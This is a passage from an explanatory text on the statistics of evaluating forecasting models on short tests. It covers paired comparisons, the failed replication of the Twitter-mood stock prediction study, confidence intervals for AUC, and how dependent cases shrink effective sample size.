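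*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with email, warns that a bootstrap over all test cases is too optimistic when few cases are discordant. In the study's 114 comparisons on one set of emails, the median number of discordant cases was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. If a forecaster has five wins, no losses and 25 ties over 30 days, its lead disappears from a bootstrap sample only when the sample misses all five winning days. That happens 0.4% of the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.008, compared with 0.063 from the exact test.

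Removing a few random days and checking whether the order changes is an even weaker test, because a ranking that depends on very few cases can still survive random deletions. If the version with Calm had two wins and no losses, its lead survives the removal of two random days in 104 of 105 cases, but removing the two winning days produces a tie. The same contrast appears in much larger comparisons. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examined rankings of language models based on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the least stable ranking, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials after random removal of 1% of the choices, but removing a selected 0.00348%, about one choice in 29,000, changed the top model.

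### How often the worse model leads

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that two models are equally good. Someone choosing between two forecasters may care more about how often the test ranks the worse one first. This depends on the models' true accuracies, the number of days in the test and how often the models disagree.

Suppose one forecaster has a true accuracy of 58% and another 55%, and exactly one of them is correct on 30% of days. On a random day, the better forecaster has a 16.5% chance of being the only one correct and a 13.5% chance of being the only one wrong. Its expected lead therefore grows by 0.03 correct forecasts per day and reaches 0.9 after 30 days. Random variation typically shifts the lead by the square root of 30 × (0.30 − 0.03²), or 3.0 correct forecasts, in either direction, which is more than three times the expected lead.

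| Test days | Better model leads | Tie | Worse model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| 30 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| 60 | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| 100 | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| 250 | 79% | 3% | 18% |

A 30-day test ranks the two models correctly only slightly more than half the time. Even with a year of trading days, the worse model comes out ahead in nearly one test out of five. These figures assume that errors on different days are independent. If errors came in runs, short tests would be even less reliable.

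The share of discordant days also matters. If the two forecasters made their errors independently, they would differ on 49% of days, and the worse one would lead in 36% of 30-day tests. If they differed on only 10% of days, the worse one would lead in 20% of tests and tie in another 21%. A paired comparison is therefore most useful for similar models, such as two versions of one network, because much of the luck is common to both and cancels out.

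Even a statistically significant result from such a short test can mislead. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that significant results from small tests tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes have the wrong sign. Both errors are severe for the two forecasters above. The exact test finds a significant difference in only about 2.6% of 30-day tests, and the worse model comes out ahead in roughly one in six of those. The true lead is 3 points, but every significant result shows a lead of at least 20, because the smallest lead that reaches significance is six wins without a loss.

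The order can remain uncertain even on much larger tests when the leading models are close. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a public ranking of 173 AI systems on 500 programming tasks. Two systems shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers ranked the systems again on 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks, with repeats allowed within each sample. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. If the systems really differ, samples of 268 tasks change the order more than new sets of 500 would, so these percentages probably overstate the uncertainty a little. But a 30-day test of forecasters has only about a ninth as many cases as those samples.

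### The failed replication

Despite its short test, the Twitter study had 2,514 citations on Google Scholar by April 2017. That year Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, published the first attempt to reproduce it on the period that Bollen and colleagues had used. Earlier attempts had failed on later data, but the effect could still have been real and vanished once traders learned of it.

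Lachanski and Pav bought the posts from Twitter, using the same search phrases. They estimate that their data include 90% of the original posts and that the rest have been deleted. They also extended the period back to 19 July 2007, the earliest start date that gave every day at least one suitable post. Bollen and colleagues had given no reason for leaving out 2007 and early 2008.

GPOMS isn't public, and Lachanski and Pav say its makers gave no meaningful response to repeated requests. Lachanski and Pav therefore built two calmness scores from lists of calm and anxious words, one with a standard text-analysis program and the other by counting words. The word-count series looked similar to the published graph of Calm, and they used it for their main tests.

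They first used a linear test, as Bollen and colleagues had, to check whether past mood improves a prediction of the daily change in the Dow that already uses past changes. On the original period, from 28 February to 3 November 2008, the word-count score gave p-values between 0.029 and 0.084, depending on how many past days the model included. These were all below the 10% limit that Bollen and colleagues had used. With the earlier months added, the p-values rose to between 0.126 and 0.294. The evidence became weaker, although more data should make a real and stable effect easier to detect.

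For the second check, Lachanski and Pav predicted the direction of the Dow on the 40 trading days from 4 November to 31 December 2008, which include the original 15. They used a linear model and a flexible non-linear one, each with and without mood, and trained them on both the extended and the original period. The results, converted into days, are as follows.

| Model | Training data from | Correct without mood | Correct with mood |
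|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2007 | 24 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Non-linear | July 2007 | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Linear | February 2008 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Non-linear | February 2008 | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Using mood as an input improved accuracy in two of the four comparisons, reduced it in one and made no difference in the other. None of these results was significant, and the most accurate model didn't use mood.

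A 40-day test is also small. A difference on it is significant only if the lead is at least 15 points, so the replication can't exclude a benefit of a few points. But it is strong evidence against an accuracy of 87%. The best result with mood was 25 of 40 days right, and a forecaster with 87% accuracy would score that low or lower only about once in 9,000 tests. The main objection is that Lachanski and Pav tested neither the original mood score nor the original network, so GPOMS might have picked up a signal that their word lists missed. They think it more likely that peculiarities of GPOMS fitted noise in the data. An earlier calculation by Pav is also evidence against a real signal of that strength. A trader whose forecasts were consistently 86.7% accurate would have a Sharpe ratio (average return above a safe investment, divided by its variability) of more than eight, far above that of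 any published strategy for timing the market.

### Short test or selected data?

Lachanski and Pav attribute the original result to three things. Bollen and colleagues compared many mood scores and models, which created more opportunities for a good score to arise by chance (a later section calculates how many). They may also have fitted choices such as the mood algorithm and the period to the data, perhaps unintentionally. Finally, striking results are easier to publish. Lachanski and Pav suspect that the starting date in particular favoured the result, but they can't prove it. Without access to GPOMS, they also can't tell how much of the result came from fitting choices to the data and how much from the preference for publishing striking results.

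The test is so short that chance alone could explain the order of the models. Calm forecast two more days correctly than the baseline, and the McNemar test shows that chance could easily produce a lead of that size. The same is true of most of the other gaps in the table. A longer test would have reduced this random error.

Thirteen correct days out of 15 are harder to explain by the short test alone, because a coin would do at least that well in only 0.37% of 15-day tests. The choice of days may have contributed. The eight networks averaged 10.4 correct days, compared with 7.5 for a coin. They all forecast the same days from the same past index values, so a favourable stretch would have raised all their scores. Bollen and colleagues write that they chose these three weeks because the market had stabilised and no unusual events occurred, which they could know only after the period was over.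 They also note that the turmoil of the preceding months may have made prediction harder. So even if the accuracy was real, it might apply only to quiet periods.

Choosing dates after seeing the data can distort a long test too. The linear check covered 178 trading days, about twelve times as many as the December test, and its result still depended on when the data began.

The study also inspired a hedge fund, according to Bischoff's (2011) *Derwent Capital's 'Twitter fund' sees negative sentiment and expects downturn*. Derwent Capital Markets, a London firm that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, started trading with the fund on 1 July 2011. It managed $40 million, according to VentureBeat's *Twitter fueled hedge fund bit the dust but it actually worked*. The Next Web (2012) reported that the firm closed the fund after one month, in which it returned 1.86%, more than the market and the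 average hedge fund. The firm then turned to selling its mood data to individual traders, and later auctioned its assets for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

Lachanski and Pav see the fund's closure as consistent with their findings. The firm's founder, Paul Hawtin, said instead that investors saw more commercial potential in a product for the public, and he told Institutional Investor that the fund had launched in the worst possible climate for raising money. The closure is poor evidence that the strategy failed, but the fund's one-month record, about 20 trading days, is also too short to show that it worked.

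## Why AUC is also unstable when positive or negative cases are few

On a test with 15 up days and 15 down days, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10, slightly more than that of accuracy on the same test. AUC averages over 225 pairs of days, but the pairs are not independent because they all come from the same 30 days. If they were independent, the standard error would be only 0.03.

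### How shared cases link the pairs

Each up day appears in 15 pairs, one with each down day. If the forecaster gives one up day a very low score, all 15 of its pairs can be ranked wrongly. Moving a single up day from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by 15/225, or about 0.067. The same mistake lowers accuracy by at most 1/30, or about 0.033. In a test with only five up days, one of them can change the AUC by 0.20, however many down days there are.

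Hanley and McNeil describe the use of all the pairs as "merely a convenience", since many of them overlap. Their formula for the standard error allows for this:

standard error = √( [ A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (P × N) ).

Here A is the AUC, P the number of positive cases and N the number of negative cases. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly drawn positives both score higher than one randomly drawn negative. Q₂ is the probability that one randomly drawn positive scores higher than both of two randomly drawn negatives.

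The first term in the square brackets, A(1 − A), is the variance of a single pair, which is ranked correctly with probability A. The second term covers the P − 1 other pairs that share its negative case. Two such pairs are both ranked correctly with probability Q₁. If they were independent, that probability would be A², so Q₁ − A² is their covariance. The third term does the same for the N − 1 other pairs that share its positive case. Pairs with no case in common are independent and add nothing to the variance.

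One can count Q₁ and Q₂ from the test cases, but Hanley and McNeil also offer a shortcut that needs only the AUC. It assumes that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, give the result as

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

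For an AUC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and A² is 0.490. With 15 positives and 15 negatives, the three terms are 0.210, 14 × 0.048 = 0.678 and 14 × 0.086 = 1.211. Their sum is 2.099, nine tenths of which comes from pairs that share a case. Dividing by 225 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.097.

An average over about 23 independent pairs would have the same standard error. Matching each up day with a different down day would give 15 independent pairs, so using all 225 combinations helps, but not by much.

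### The rarer class sets the precision

The next table applies the formula to an AUC of 0.70 on tests of different sizes. The last column is the number of independent pairs that would give the same standard error.

| Positives | Negatives | Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin | Worth in independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0.141 | ±0.28 | 11 |
| 5 | 250 | 1,250 | 0.132 | ±0.26 | 12 |
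| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.107 | ±0.21 | 18 |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 0.097 | ±0.19 | 23 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.052 | ±0.10 | 77 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.037 | ±0.07 | 155 |

With five positives and 25 negatives, the AUC has a standard error of 0.141. Increasing the negatives to 250 lowers it only to 0.132, and adding more could not bring it below about 0.13, because the AUC still depends on which five positives happened to be in the test set. In a test set of the original size but with ten positives and 20 negatives, the standard error is 0.107. A forecaster of rare events, such as sharp market falls, can therefore have a test window of a year and still have a very uncertain AUC.

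The shortcut's standard error depends on which class is smaller. It is 0.141 for 5 positives and 25 negatives but 0.117 for 25 positives and 5 negatives, because the exponential assumption makes the positives' scores more spread out, so adding positives reduces the error more than adding negatives. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal spread, the standard error would be about 0.13 in both cases.

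*A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) proposes a confidence interval that needs only the AUC and the total number of cases, not the size of each class. For an AUC of 0.70 on 30 cases, it uses a standard error of 0.099 however the cases are split. That is about right for 15 cases in each class but far too small for 5 in one and 25 in the other. In the paper's simulations, the nominal 95% interval worked fairly well when the classes were equal in size, but its median coverage fell to 76% when one class was nine times as large as the other.

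Standard errors estimated from small tests also tend to be too low. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, simulated 5,000 test sets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, overlap between the classes and spread. On continuous scores, the Hanley-McNeil formula and two other methods gave similar results once each class had more than 30 cases. In smaller tests all three tended to underestimate the variation, especially when the forecaster separated the classes well. Cho and colleagues attribute part of the underestimate to the denominator, P × N, which they replace with (P − 1) × (N − 1). This change raises the standard error from 0.097 to 0.103 for classes of 15 and 15 cases, and from 0.141 to 0.161 for classes of 5 and 25.

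When the scores take only a few distinct values, the Hanley-McNeil formula often overestimates the standard error instead. In Cleves's simulations with four to eight rating levels, its standard errors were mostly larger than those from the other two methods, and often larger than the true variation. A language model that outputs only round probabilities, such as 60% or 70%, also produces only a few distinct scores.

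### DeLong's method for one AUC

The exponential shortcut is useful for planning a test, before there are any scores. Once the scores exist, most analysts use a method from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988). This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions and breaks the AUC back down into one number per case.

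For each positive case, compute the share of negatives that score lower, counting ties as half. For each negative case, compute the share of positives that score higher. The average of either set of shares is the AUC. Then calculate the variance of the shares within each class (the sum of the squared distances from the AUC, divided by the number of cases minus one). The variance of the AUC is

(variance of the positives' shares) / P + (variance of the negatives' shares) / N.

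The ten trading days from the first section, with six up days and four down days, show how this works.

| Up day | Share of down days it beats | Down day | Share of up days that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.63 | | |
| 6 | 0.50 | | |

Both sets of shares average 0.77. The up days' shares have a variance of 0.040, which divided by six is 0.007. The down days' shares have a variance of 0.099, which divided by four is 0.025. The total is 0.031, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.18. Almost four fifths of the variance comes from the four down days, mainly because the forecaster gave day 2 a high score although the market fell.

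The usual interval, the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.42 to 1.12, although an AUC can't exceed 1. A common remedy is the logit transformation, which replaces the AUC, A, with log(A / (1 − A)), a quantity with no upper or lower limit. Its standard error is approximately that of the AUC divided by A(1 − A), here 1.00. The analyst computes the interval on the new scale, then converts its two ends back to AUCs, which gives 0.32 to 0.96 for the ten days.

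The logit transformation can change the conclusion. With 15 positive and 15 negative cases, an AUC of 0.70 has a Hanley-McNeil standard error of 0.097. The plain interval runs from 0.51 to 0.89, which seems to exclude 0.5, the AUC of a forecaster without skill. The logit interval runs from 0.49 to 0.85 and includes 0.5. The Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the scores of one class tend to be higher and uses the same pair counts as the AUC, gives a p-value of about 0.06, which agrees with the logit interval.

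### Two AUCs on the same cases

When two forecasters face the same days, part of the luck cancels out, as it does with accuracy. The variance of the difference between the AUCs A₁ and A₂ is

variance of A₁ + variance of A₂ − 2 × covariance of A₁ and A₂.

DeLong's method calculates the covariance from the same shares as before. Each positive case has two shares, one under each forecaster. The method subtracts A₁ from the first share and A₂ from the second, then multiplies the two results. It adds up these products over the positives and divides the sum by P − 1 and then by P. It does the same for the negatives with N − 1 and N, and adds the two totals to get the covariance. If the same cases are easy or hard for both forecasters, most products are positive, and the covariance makes the estimated difference between the AUCs more precise.

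Suppose a second forecaster gives the ten days the same scores as the first, except for a score of 0.60 instead of 0.69 on day 2. Day 10, an up day with a score of 0.66, now outranks day 2, which adds one correct pair out of 24 and raises the AUC from 0.77 to 0.81. The variances of the two AUCs are 0.031 and 0.022, and their covariance is 0.025. Including the covariance reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.23 to 0.059, but the difference of 0.042 is still smaller than its standard error.

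Hanley and McNeil had already covered paired comparisons in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). Their method assumed normal distributions and needed a printed table to convert the correlation between two sets of ratings into a correlation between the AUCs. DeLong and colleagues removed both requirements. The version without covariance is still correct for AUCs from two separate sets of cases, and the manual for the statistics program MedCalc describes this use in *Comparison of ROC Curves*.

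### A lead of 0.05 with 15 and 15 cases

Suppose two forecasters have true AUCs of 0.75 and 0.70, and the test contains 15 positives and 15 negatives. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the standard errors of their measured AUCs are 0.090 and 0.097. How precisely the test measures the lead of 0.05 also depends on the correlation between the two measured AUCs.

In *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, Shu and Zou (2022) used simulation to find typical correlations between the AUCs of two tests. When scores were equally spread out in the two classes, correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 between the tests' scores within each class gave AUC correlations of about 0.15, 0.42 and 0.71. The table uses these values and adds one for nearly identical forecasters. The last column assumes the measured difference follows a bell curve.

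| Correlation between the AUCs | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin | Worse model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.132 | ±0.26 | 35% |
| 0.15 | 0.122 | ±0.24 | 34% |
| 0.42 | 0.101 | ±0.20 | 31% |
| 0.71 | 0.071 | ±0.14 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 0.030 | ±0.06 | 5% |

A measured lead of 0.05 is within the margin in every row. For such a lead to be significant, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.96. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of one network but not for two different designs. At a correlation of 0.42, the worse forecaster scores higher in almost a third of tests.

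Testing methods on the same cases can make a larger difference visible even when the test set is small. Shu and Zou cite Biglands and colleagues, who compared ways of detecting poor blood supply to the heart on the same scans of 50 patients, 19 of whom had the condition. The best method had an AUC of 0.92 and the worst 0.80, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.02 to 0.21. The methods' blood-flow measurements agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.88. Shu and Zou calculate that, if the AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, a new study would need 127 patients for an 80% chance that the interval for the difference lies entirely above 0.05. Ignoring the correlation would raise the estimate to 434 patients.

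### Which intervals hold up in small tests

*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) tested intervals for AUC on simulated credit scores. A bank wants borrowers who later default (fail to repay) to have worse scores than those who don't. Large corporate borrowers seldom default, so a year's data can easily contain fewer than 20 defaults among hundreds of borrowers.

Tasche drew scores from two bell curves with a true AUC of 0.716, keeping the number of survivors at 250 and varying the number of defaults from 5 to 50. For each number of defaults, he simulated 100 data sets and computed 95% intervals by the bootstrap (999 resamples) and by a normal approximation. He counted how many intervals contained the true AUC and how many contained the no-skill value of 0.5. For comparison, the last column gives the number of data sets in which the exact Mann-Whitney test failed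 to detect any skill.

| Defaults | True AUC in bootstrap interval | True AUC in normal interval | 0.5 in bootstrap interval | 0.5 in normal interval | Mann-Whitney test finds no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 88 | 38 | 47 | 57 |
| 10 | 86 | 87 | 24 | 27 | 29 |
| 15 | 88 | 92 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 93 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 20 or fewer defaults, bootstrap intervals exclude an AUC of 0.5 more often than the exact test does, so Tasche concludes that they are too narrow. He prefers the normal interval in that range, although its coverage also falls below 95% when defaults are fewest.

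The evidence is convincing up to 15 defaults. If the bootstrap's true coverage were 95%, there would be a less than 1% chance that 88 or fewer of the 100 intervals contained the true AUC. At 20 defaults the evidence is weak, because the bootstrap intervals contained the true AUC 95 times out of 100, as expected, and the comparison with the exact test depends on three of the 100 data sets.

Tasche attributes the overly narrow bootstrap intervals partly to how few distinct resamples are possible when there are very few defaults. Five defaults allow only 126, ignoring order. But 15 defaults allow more than 77 million, and the intervals are still too narrow there, which Tasche himself finds surprising. A likelier reason is that a small sample often understates how much scores vary, which resampling can't correct. In one of his simulations with 17 rating grades instead of continuous scores, all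 five defaults happened to have bad ratings. The measured AUC was 0.95 and the bootstrap interval ran from 0.91 to 1.00, although the true value was 0.71.

Shu and Zou's results look much better. They used DeLong's variance with the logit transformation and simulated 10,000 data sets for each setting. Coverage stayed between about 94% and 96% in every setting, even with 63 cases in total for a single AUC and 56 for a difference between two AUCs.

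The two studies are consistent if we compare the number of cases in the rarer class rather than the total. Tasche's smallest data sets had 255 cases but only five defaults, while Shu and Zou's smallest had about 60 cases, with at least 20 in the rarer class. Tasche's intervals also worked well with 20 or more defaults. Shu and Zou's totals were small only when one of the AUCs was 0.9. For a single AUC of 0.7, their smallest data set had 111 cases, 37 of them in the rarer class. Their results therefore don't show that the method is reliable for a mediocre forecaster tested on 30 days.

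The studies also tested different intervals, but Kottas and colleagues directly compared intervals with and without the logit transformation. In their simulations with 20 positives, 20 negatives and a true AUC of 0.9, three intervals without it had coverage of only 88% to 90%. The logit interval was slightly too cautious at this size, with coverage of up to 96%. It also performed better with unequal classes. Its median coverage was still 95% when one class had twice as many cases as the other, and fell only slightly when one had nine times as many.

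None of these simulations used exactly 15 positives and 15 negatives, but the logit interval is the best supported choice for a test of that size. It fails when the ranking is perfect, because every share is then 1, which makes DeLong's variance zero and the logit infinite. Perfect rankings occurred in 14 of the 10,000 simulated tests with 20 positives, 20 negatives and a true AUC of 0.9, and they become more common as the classes shrink. One substitute is the Wilson interval, with the AUC in place of the accuracy and the total number of cases as n. Kottas and colleagues found that it had nearly 95% coverage at an AUC of 0.9 with classes of equal size. For a perfect ranking of 15 positives and 15 negatives, it runs from 0.89 to 1. But it doesn't account for the size of each class, so it would be far too narrow for three positives and 27 negatives.

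### Is AUC noisier than accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether AUC or accuracy is better for comparing models. In *AUC* (2003), Ling, Huang and Zhang argue that AUC should replace accuracy because it is more "discriminating", meaning that AUC separates models tied on accuracy more often than accuracy separates models tied on AUC.

They checked this by listing every possible ranking of small test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives. They counted the upper half of each ranking as positive forecasts. For ten cases, they found 9,416 pairs of rankings with the same accuracy but different AUCs, and only 618 with the same AUC but different accuracies. For 16 cases, the first kind of pair was about 19 times as common as the second. When both measures differed, both were higher for the same ranking in 96% of pairs for ten cases and 94% for 16.

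AUC reflects differences in ranking that accuracy misses. For a model with an accuracy of 80% on ten balanced cases, one positive must be in the lower half of the ranking and one negative in the upper half. The AUC is 0.96 if both are next to the middle and 0.64 if they are at the far ends. The two measures can also put models in opposite orders. In Ling and colleagues' counterexample, one model has an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 60%, and another has an AUC of 0.64 and an accuracy of 80%.

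This argument is about ties, not sampling error. With 15 positives and 15 negatives, AUC has 226 possible values and accuracy only 31, so forecasters will rarely tie for the highest AUC. But a different forecaster could easily come out ahead on a new set of 30 days.

Hanczar and colleagues (2010) examined sampling error and reached a less favourable conclusion about AUC. *Is the AUC the Best Measure?* (Rice, 2010), an opinion piece by the head of an analytics firm, summarises their simulations of up to 1,000 observations. Estimates of AUC were further from the true value than estimates of the error rate, most of all in small samples and in samples with unequal classes. Hanczar and colleagues advised caution with AUC unless the sample is very large, and found no simple rule for how large that is. They estimated AUC by reusing the training cases, for instance by cross-validation, which adds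 errors that a separate test set avoids (a later section covers these).

Rice concludes that accuracy is a safer measure than AUC, partly because a valid test for the difference between two AUCs would not be simple. But DeLong's test had been available since 1988. Rice's argument that AUC varies more than accuracy is sounder, though a noisier measure can still be better at detecting skill if skill has a larger effect on it.

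Suppose the scores on up days and down days are normally distributed with equal spread, and the AUC is 0.70. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the forecaster's accuracy is 0.64. On 15 up days and 15 down days, the standard error is about 0.10 for the AUC and 0.09 for the accuracy, so the AUC is slightly noisier, as Hanczar and colleagues would expect. But the AUC is 0.20 above its no-skill value of 0.50, or 2.1 standard errors, while the accuracy is 0.14 above the same value, or 1.7 standard errors. Accuracy would need about one and a half times as many days to be as many standard errors above chance as the AUC.

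AUC's advantage over accuracy depends on balanced classes and on scores that are informative over their whole range. If users care only about decisions at one fixed threshold, a better ranking elsewhere doesn't help them, and accuracy measures what they need. With three positives and 27 negatives, the standard error of an AUC of 0.70 rises to about 0.18, twice that of an accuracy of 64% on the same 30 days. Accuracy is then more stable, but a rule that always forecasts "no event" has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.5.

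## Why thirty days can hold fewer than thirty independent tests

The standard errors so far all assume independent test cases. If two forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, the second adds less information than an independent case would. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would provide as much information as the dependent ones. In forecasting, it is often well below the number of forecasts, because good and bad results can come in runs, targets can overlap, and many stocks can move together on the same day.

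### Runs of hits and misses

Suppose the results on successive days (1 for a correct forecast, 0 for a wrong one) have a correlation of ρ, results two days apart a correlation of ρ², and so on. The variance of the accuracy then includes a covariance for every pair of days. Each day has two neighbours with correlation ρ, two more with ρ² and so on, so the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + …), which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effective sample size is therefore about

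n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

If the correlation between one day's result (right or wrong) and the next is ρ = 0.3, 60 daily forecasts are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 55% would then be right 68.5% of the time after a correct forecast and 38.5% of the time after a wrong one. The standard error of its measured accuracy over 60 days would be 8.8 percentage points, compared with 6.4 if the results were independent.

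Thirty such days provide about as much information as 16 independent days. Using 16 instead of 30 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for an accuracy of 66.7% from 49%–81% to about 43%–84%. This substitution is only a rough approximation because the correction is designed for variances, not the whole binomial distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests of language models.

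For one-day-ahead forecasts of direction, the correction may be close to zero. If the market is equally likely to rise or fall each day whatever happened before, any forecast made from past data has a 50% chance of being right, and yesterday's result doesn't help predict today's. Results are also independent for a skilled forecaster whose chance of being right never changes. Hits and misses cluster only if that chance drifts, for instance because the forecaster does well in calm weeks and badly in turbulent ones.

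Thirty days are too few to tell which case applies. The standard error of a correlation estimated from 30 successive results is about 1/√30, or 0.18, so a true value of 0.3 is less than two standard errors from zero. A researcher could easily find no significant correlation even when the true one is large enough to halve the effective sample size.

### Overlapping targets

Dependence is unavoidable when the forecast horizon is longer than the gap between forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts every day how much the market will move over the next five trading days. Monday's target and Tuesday's target share four of their five daily moves. Even if the daily moves are independent, the correlation between two targets is 0.8 for forecasts made one day apart, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and reaches zero only at five days. The variance of an average over the targets grows by a factor of

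1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 5.

So 60 daily forecasts are worth about 12, which is also the number of separate five-day periods they cover. A 30-day test has six.

Overlap removes slightly fewer independent tests when the forecasts are of direction, because two overlapping periods can differ in sign. If daily moves follow a bell curve around zero, the signs of periods that start one, two, three and four days apart have correlations of about 0.59, 0.41, 0.26 and 0.13. A forecaster that predicts "up" every day then has the equivalent of about 16 independent forecasts out of 60. One that often switches between "up" and "down" has more, because the same market move makes some of its overlapping forecasts right and others wrong.

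Overlap also affects the boundary between training and test data. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes a free forecasting application in which the last training rows have targets dated up to h − 1 periods after the first test forecast, where h is the horizon. Nobody could have known those outcomes when making that forecast. The application removes these rows only if the user turns that option on.

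### Many stocks on the same days

Researchers often enlarge a short test by forecasting many stocks. Twenty stocks over 15 days give 300 forecasts, but news that moves the whole market can make most of a day's forecasts right or wrong together. The standard correction, the design effect, comes from survey research, where ten people from one street are less informative than ten from different towns. With m cases in each group and a correlation of ρ between cases in the same group,

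design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and the effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect for 20 stocks is 6.7, so the 300 forecasts are worth about 45. For a true accuracy of 55%, the standard error is 7.4 points instead of the 2.9 that 300 independent forecasts would give.

| Stocks | Forecasts over 15 days | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 |
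|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 75 | 54 | 34 |
| 20 | 300 | 103 | 45 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 138 | 49 |
| 500 | 7,500 | 147 | 50 |

Adding more stocks can't raise the effective number above the number of days divided by ρ, which is 50 for 15 days at ρ = 0.3. Overlapping targets lower the effective number further. Sixty daily forecasts of five-day moves for each of 20 stocks make 1,200 forecasts, but they cover only 12 separate periods. That leaves 240 forecasts without overlap, which the design effect reduces to about 36.

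In this formula, ρ is the correlation between hits, which depends on the forecasts as well as the stocks. If a forecaster predicts "up" for all 20 stocks, a market-wide fall makes most of the predictions wrong. If it predicts "up" for ten and "down" for ten, the same fall hurts the "up" predictions and helps the "down" ones, so much of its effect on the total number of hits cancels out.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the design effect on real test results for language models. One test, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school maths problems, with many variants built from each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored the same model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. The correlation between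 variants of one template was about 0.74, so a model that solved one variant usually solved the others.

The simple formula predicted that concentrating the problems on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but on held-out problems the factor was 3.5. The prediction was too low because the sets of 100 templates overlapped heavily, as did Flint and colleagues' repeated draws from the same 300 people. Correcting for this overlap made the prediction almost exact.

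Correlations can also be much weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation between tasks from the same project was below 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

Questions about world events can depend on each other even more than stocks do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a model answering questions in 2023 about US politics in 2025, when each side has an even chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. A careful forecaster hedges on every question that depends on the election. A model that picks a winner and answers everything accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one, so it is much more likely than the careful forecaster to come first. If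 40 of 100 questions depend entirely on the election, that one event decides 40 percentage points of that model's accuracy.

### When most days in the window rise

Even if the results are independent, a short window may have an unusual base rate (share of up days). Suppose a market rises on 53% of days in the long run. By chance alone, about one 20-day window in five will contain 13 or more up days. In a window with exactly 13, always predicting "up" is 65% accurate.

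Forecasters that predict "up" more often than "down" also benefit. When 65% of days rise, one that predicts "up" on a random 80% of days has an expected accuracy of 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35, or 59%, while one that predicts "up" on a random half of days has an expected accuracy of 50%. The first looks better, though neither has any skill. When only 35% of days rise, the first has an expected accuracy of 41% and the order reverses. A ranking by accuracy can therefore depend on which model happened to favour the direction in which the market moved most often.

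Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a test that removes this advantage. It asks whether a forecaster gets more days right than its own mix of "up" and "down" calls would if they had no connection with the outcomes. If u is the share of up days and f the share of "up" forecasts, the accuracy expected without any connection is

u × f + (1 − u) × (1 − f).

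The test divides the accuracy in excess of this by its standard error. The formula in the documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for Python, simplifies to

standard error = 2 × √( u(1 − u) × f(1 − f) / n ).

Suppose a forecaster predicts a rise on 16 of the 20 days and is right on 15 days, 12 up days and three down days. Its accuracy is 75%, the expected accuracy is 59% and the standard error is 8.5 points. The statistic is 1.88, and the one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the forecaster's favour, is 0.03. Comparing the 15 correct days with coin tosses would give a p-value of 0.02.

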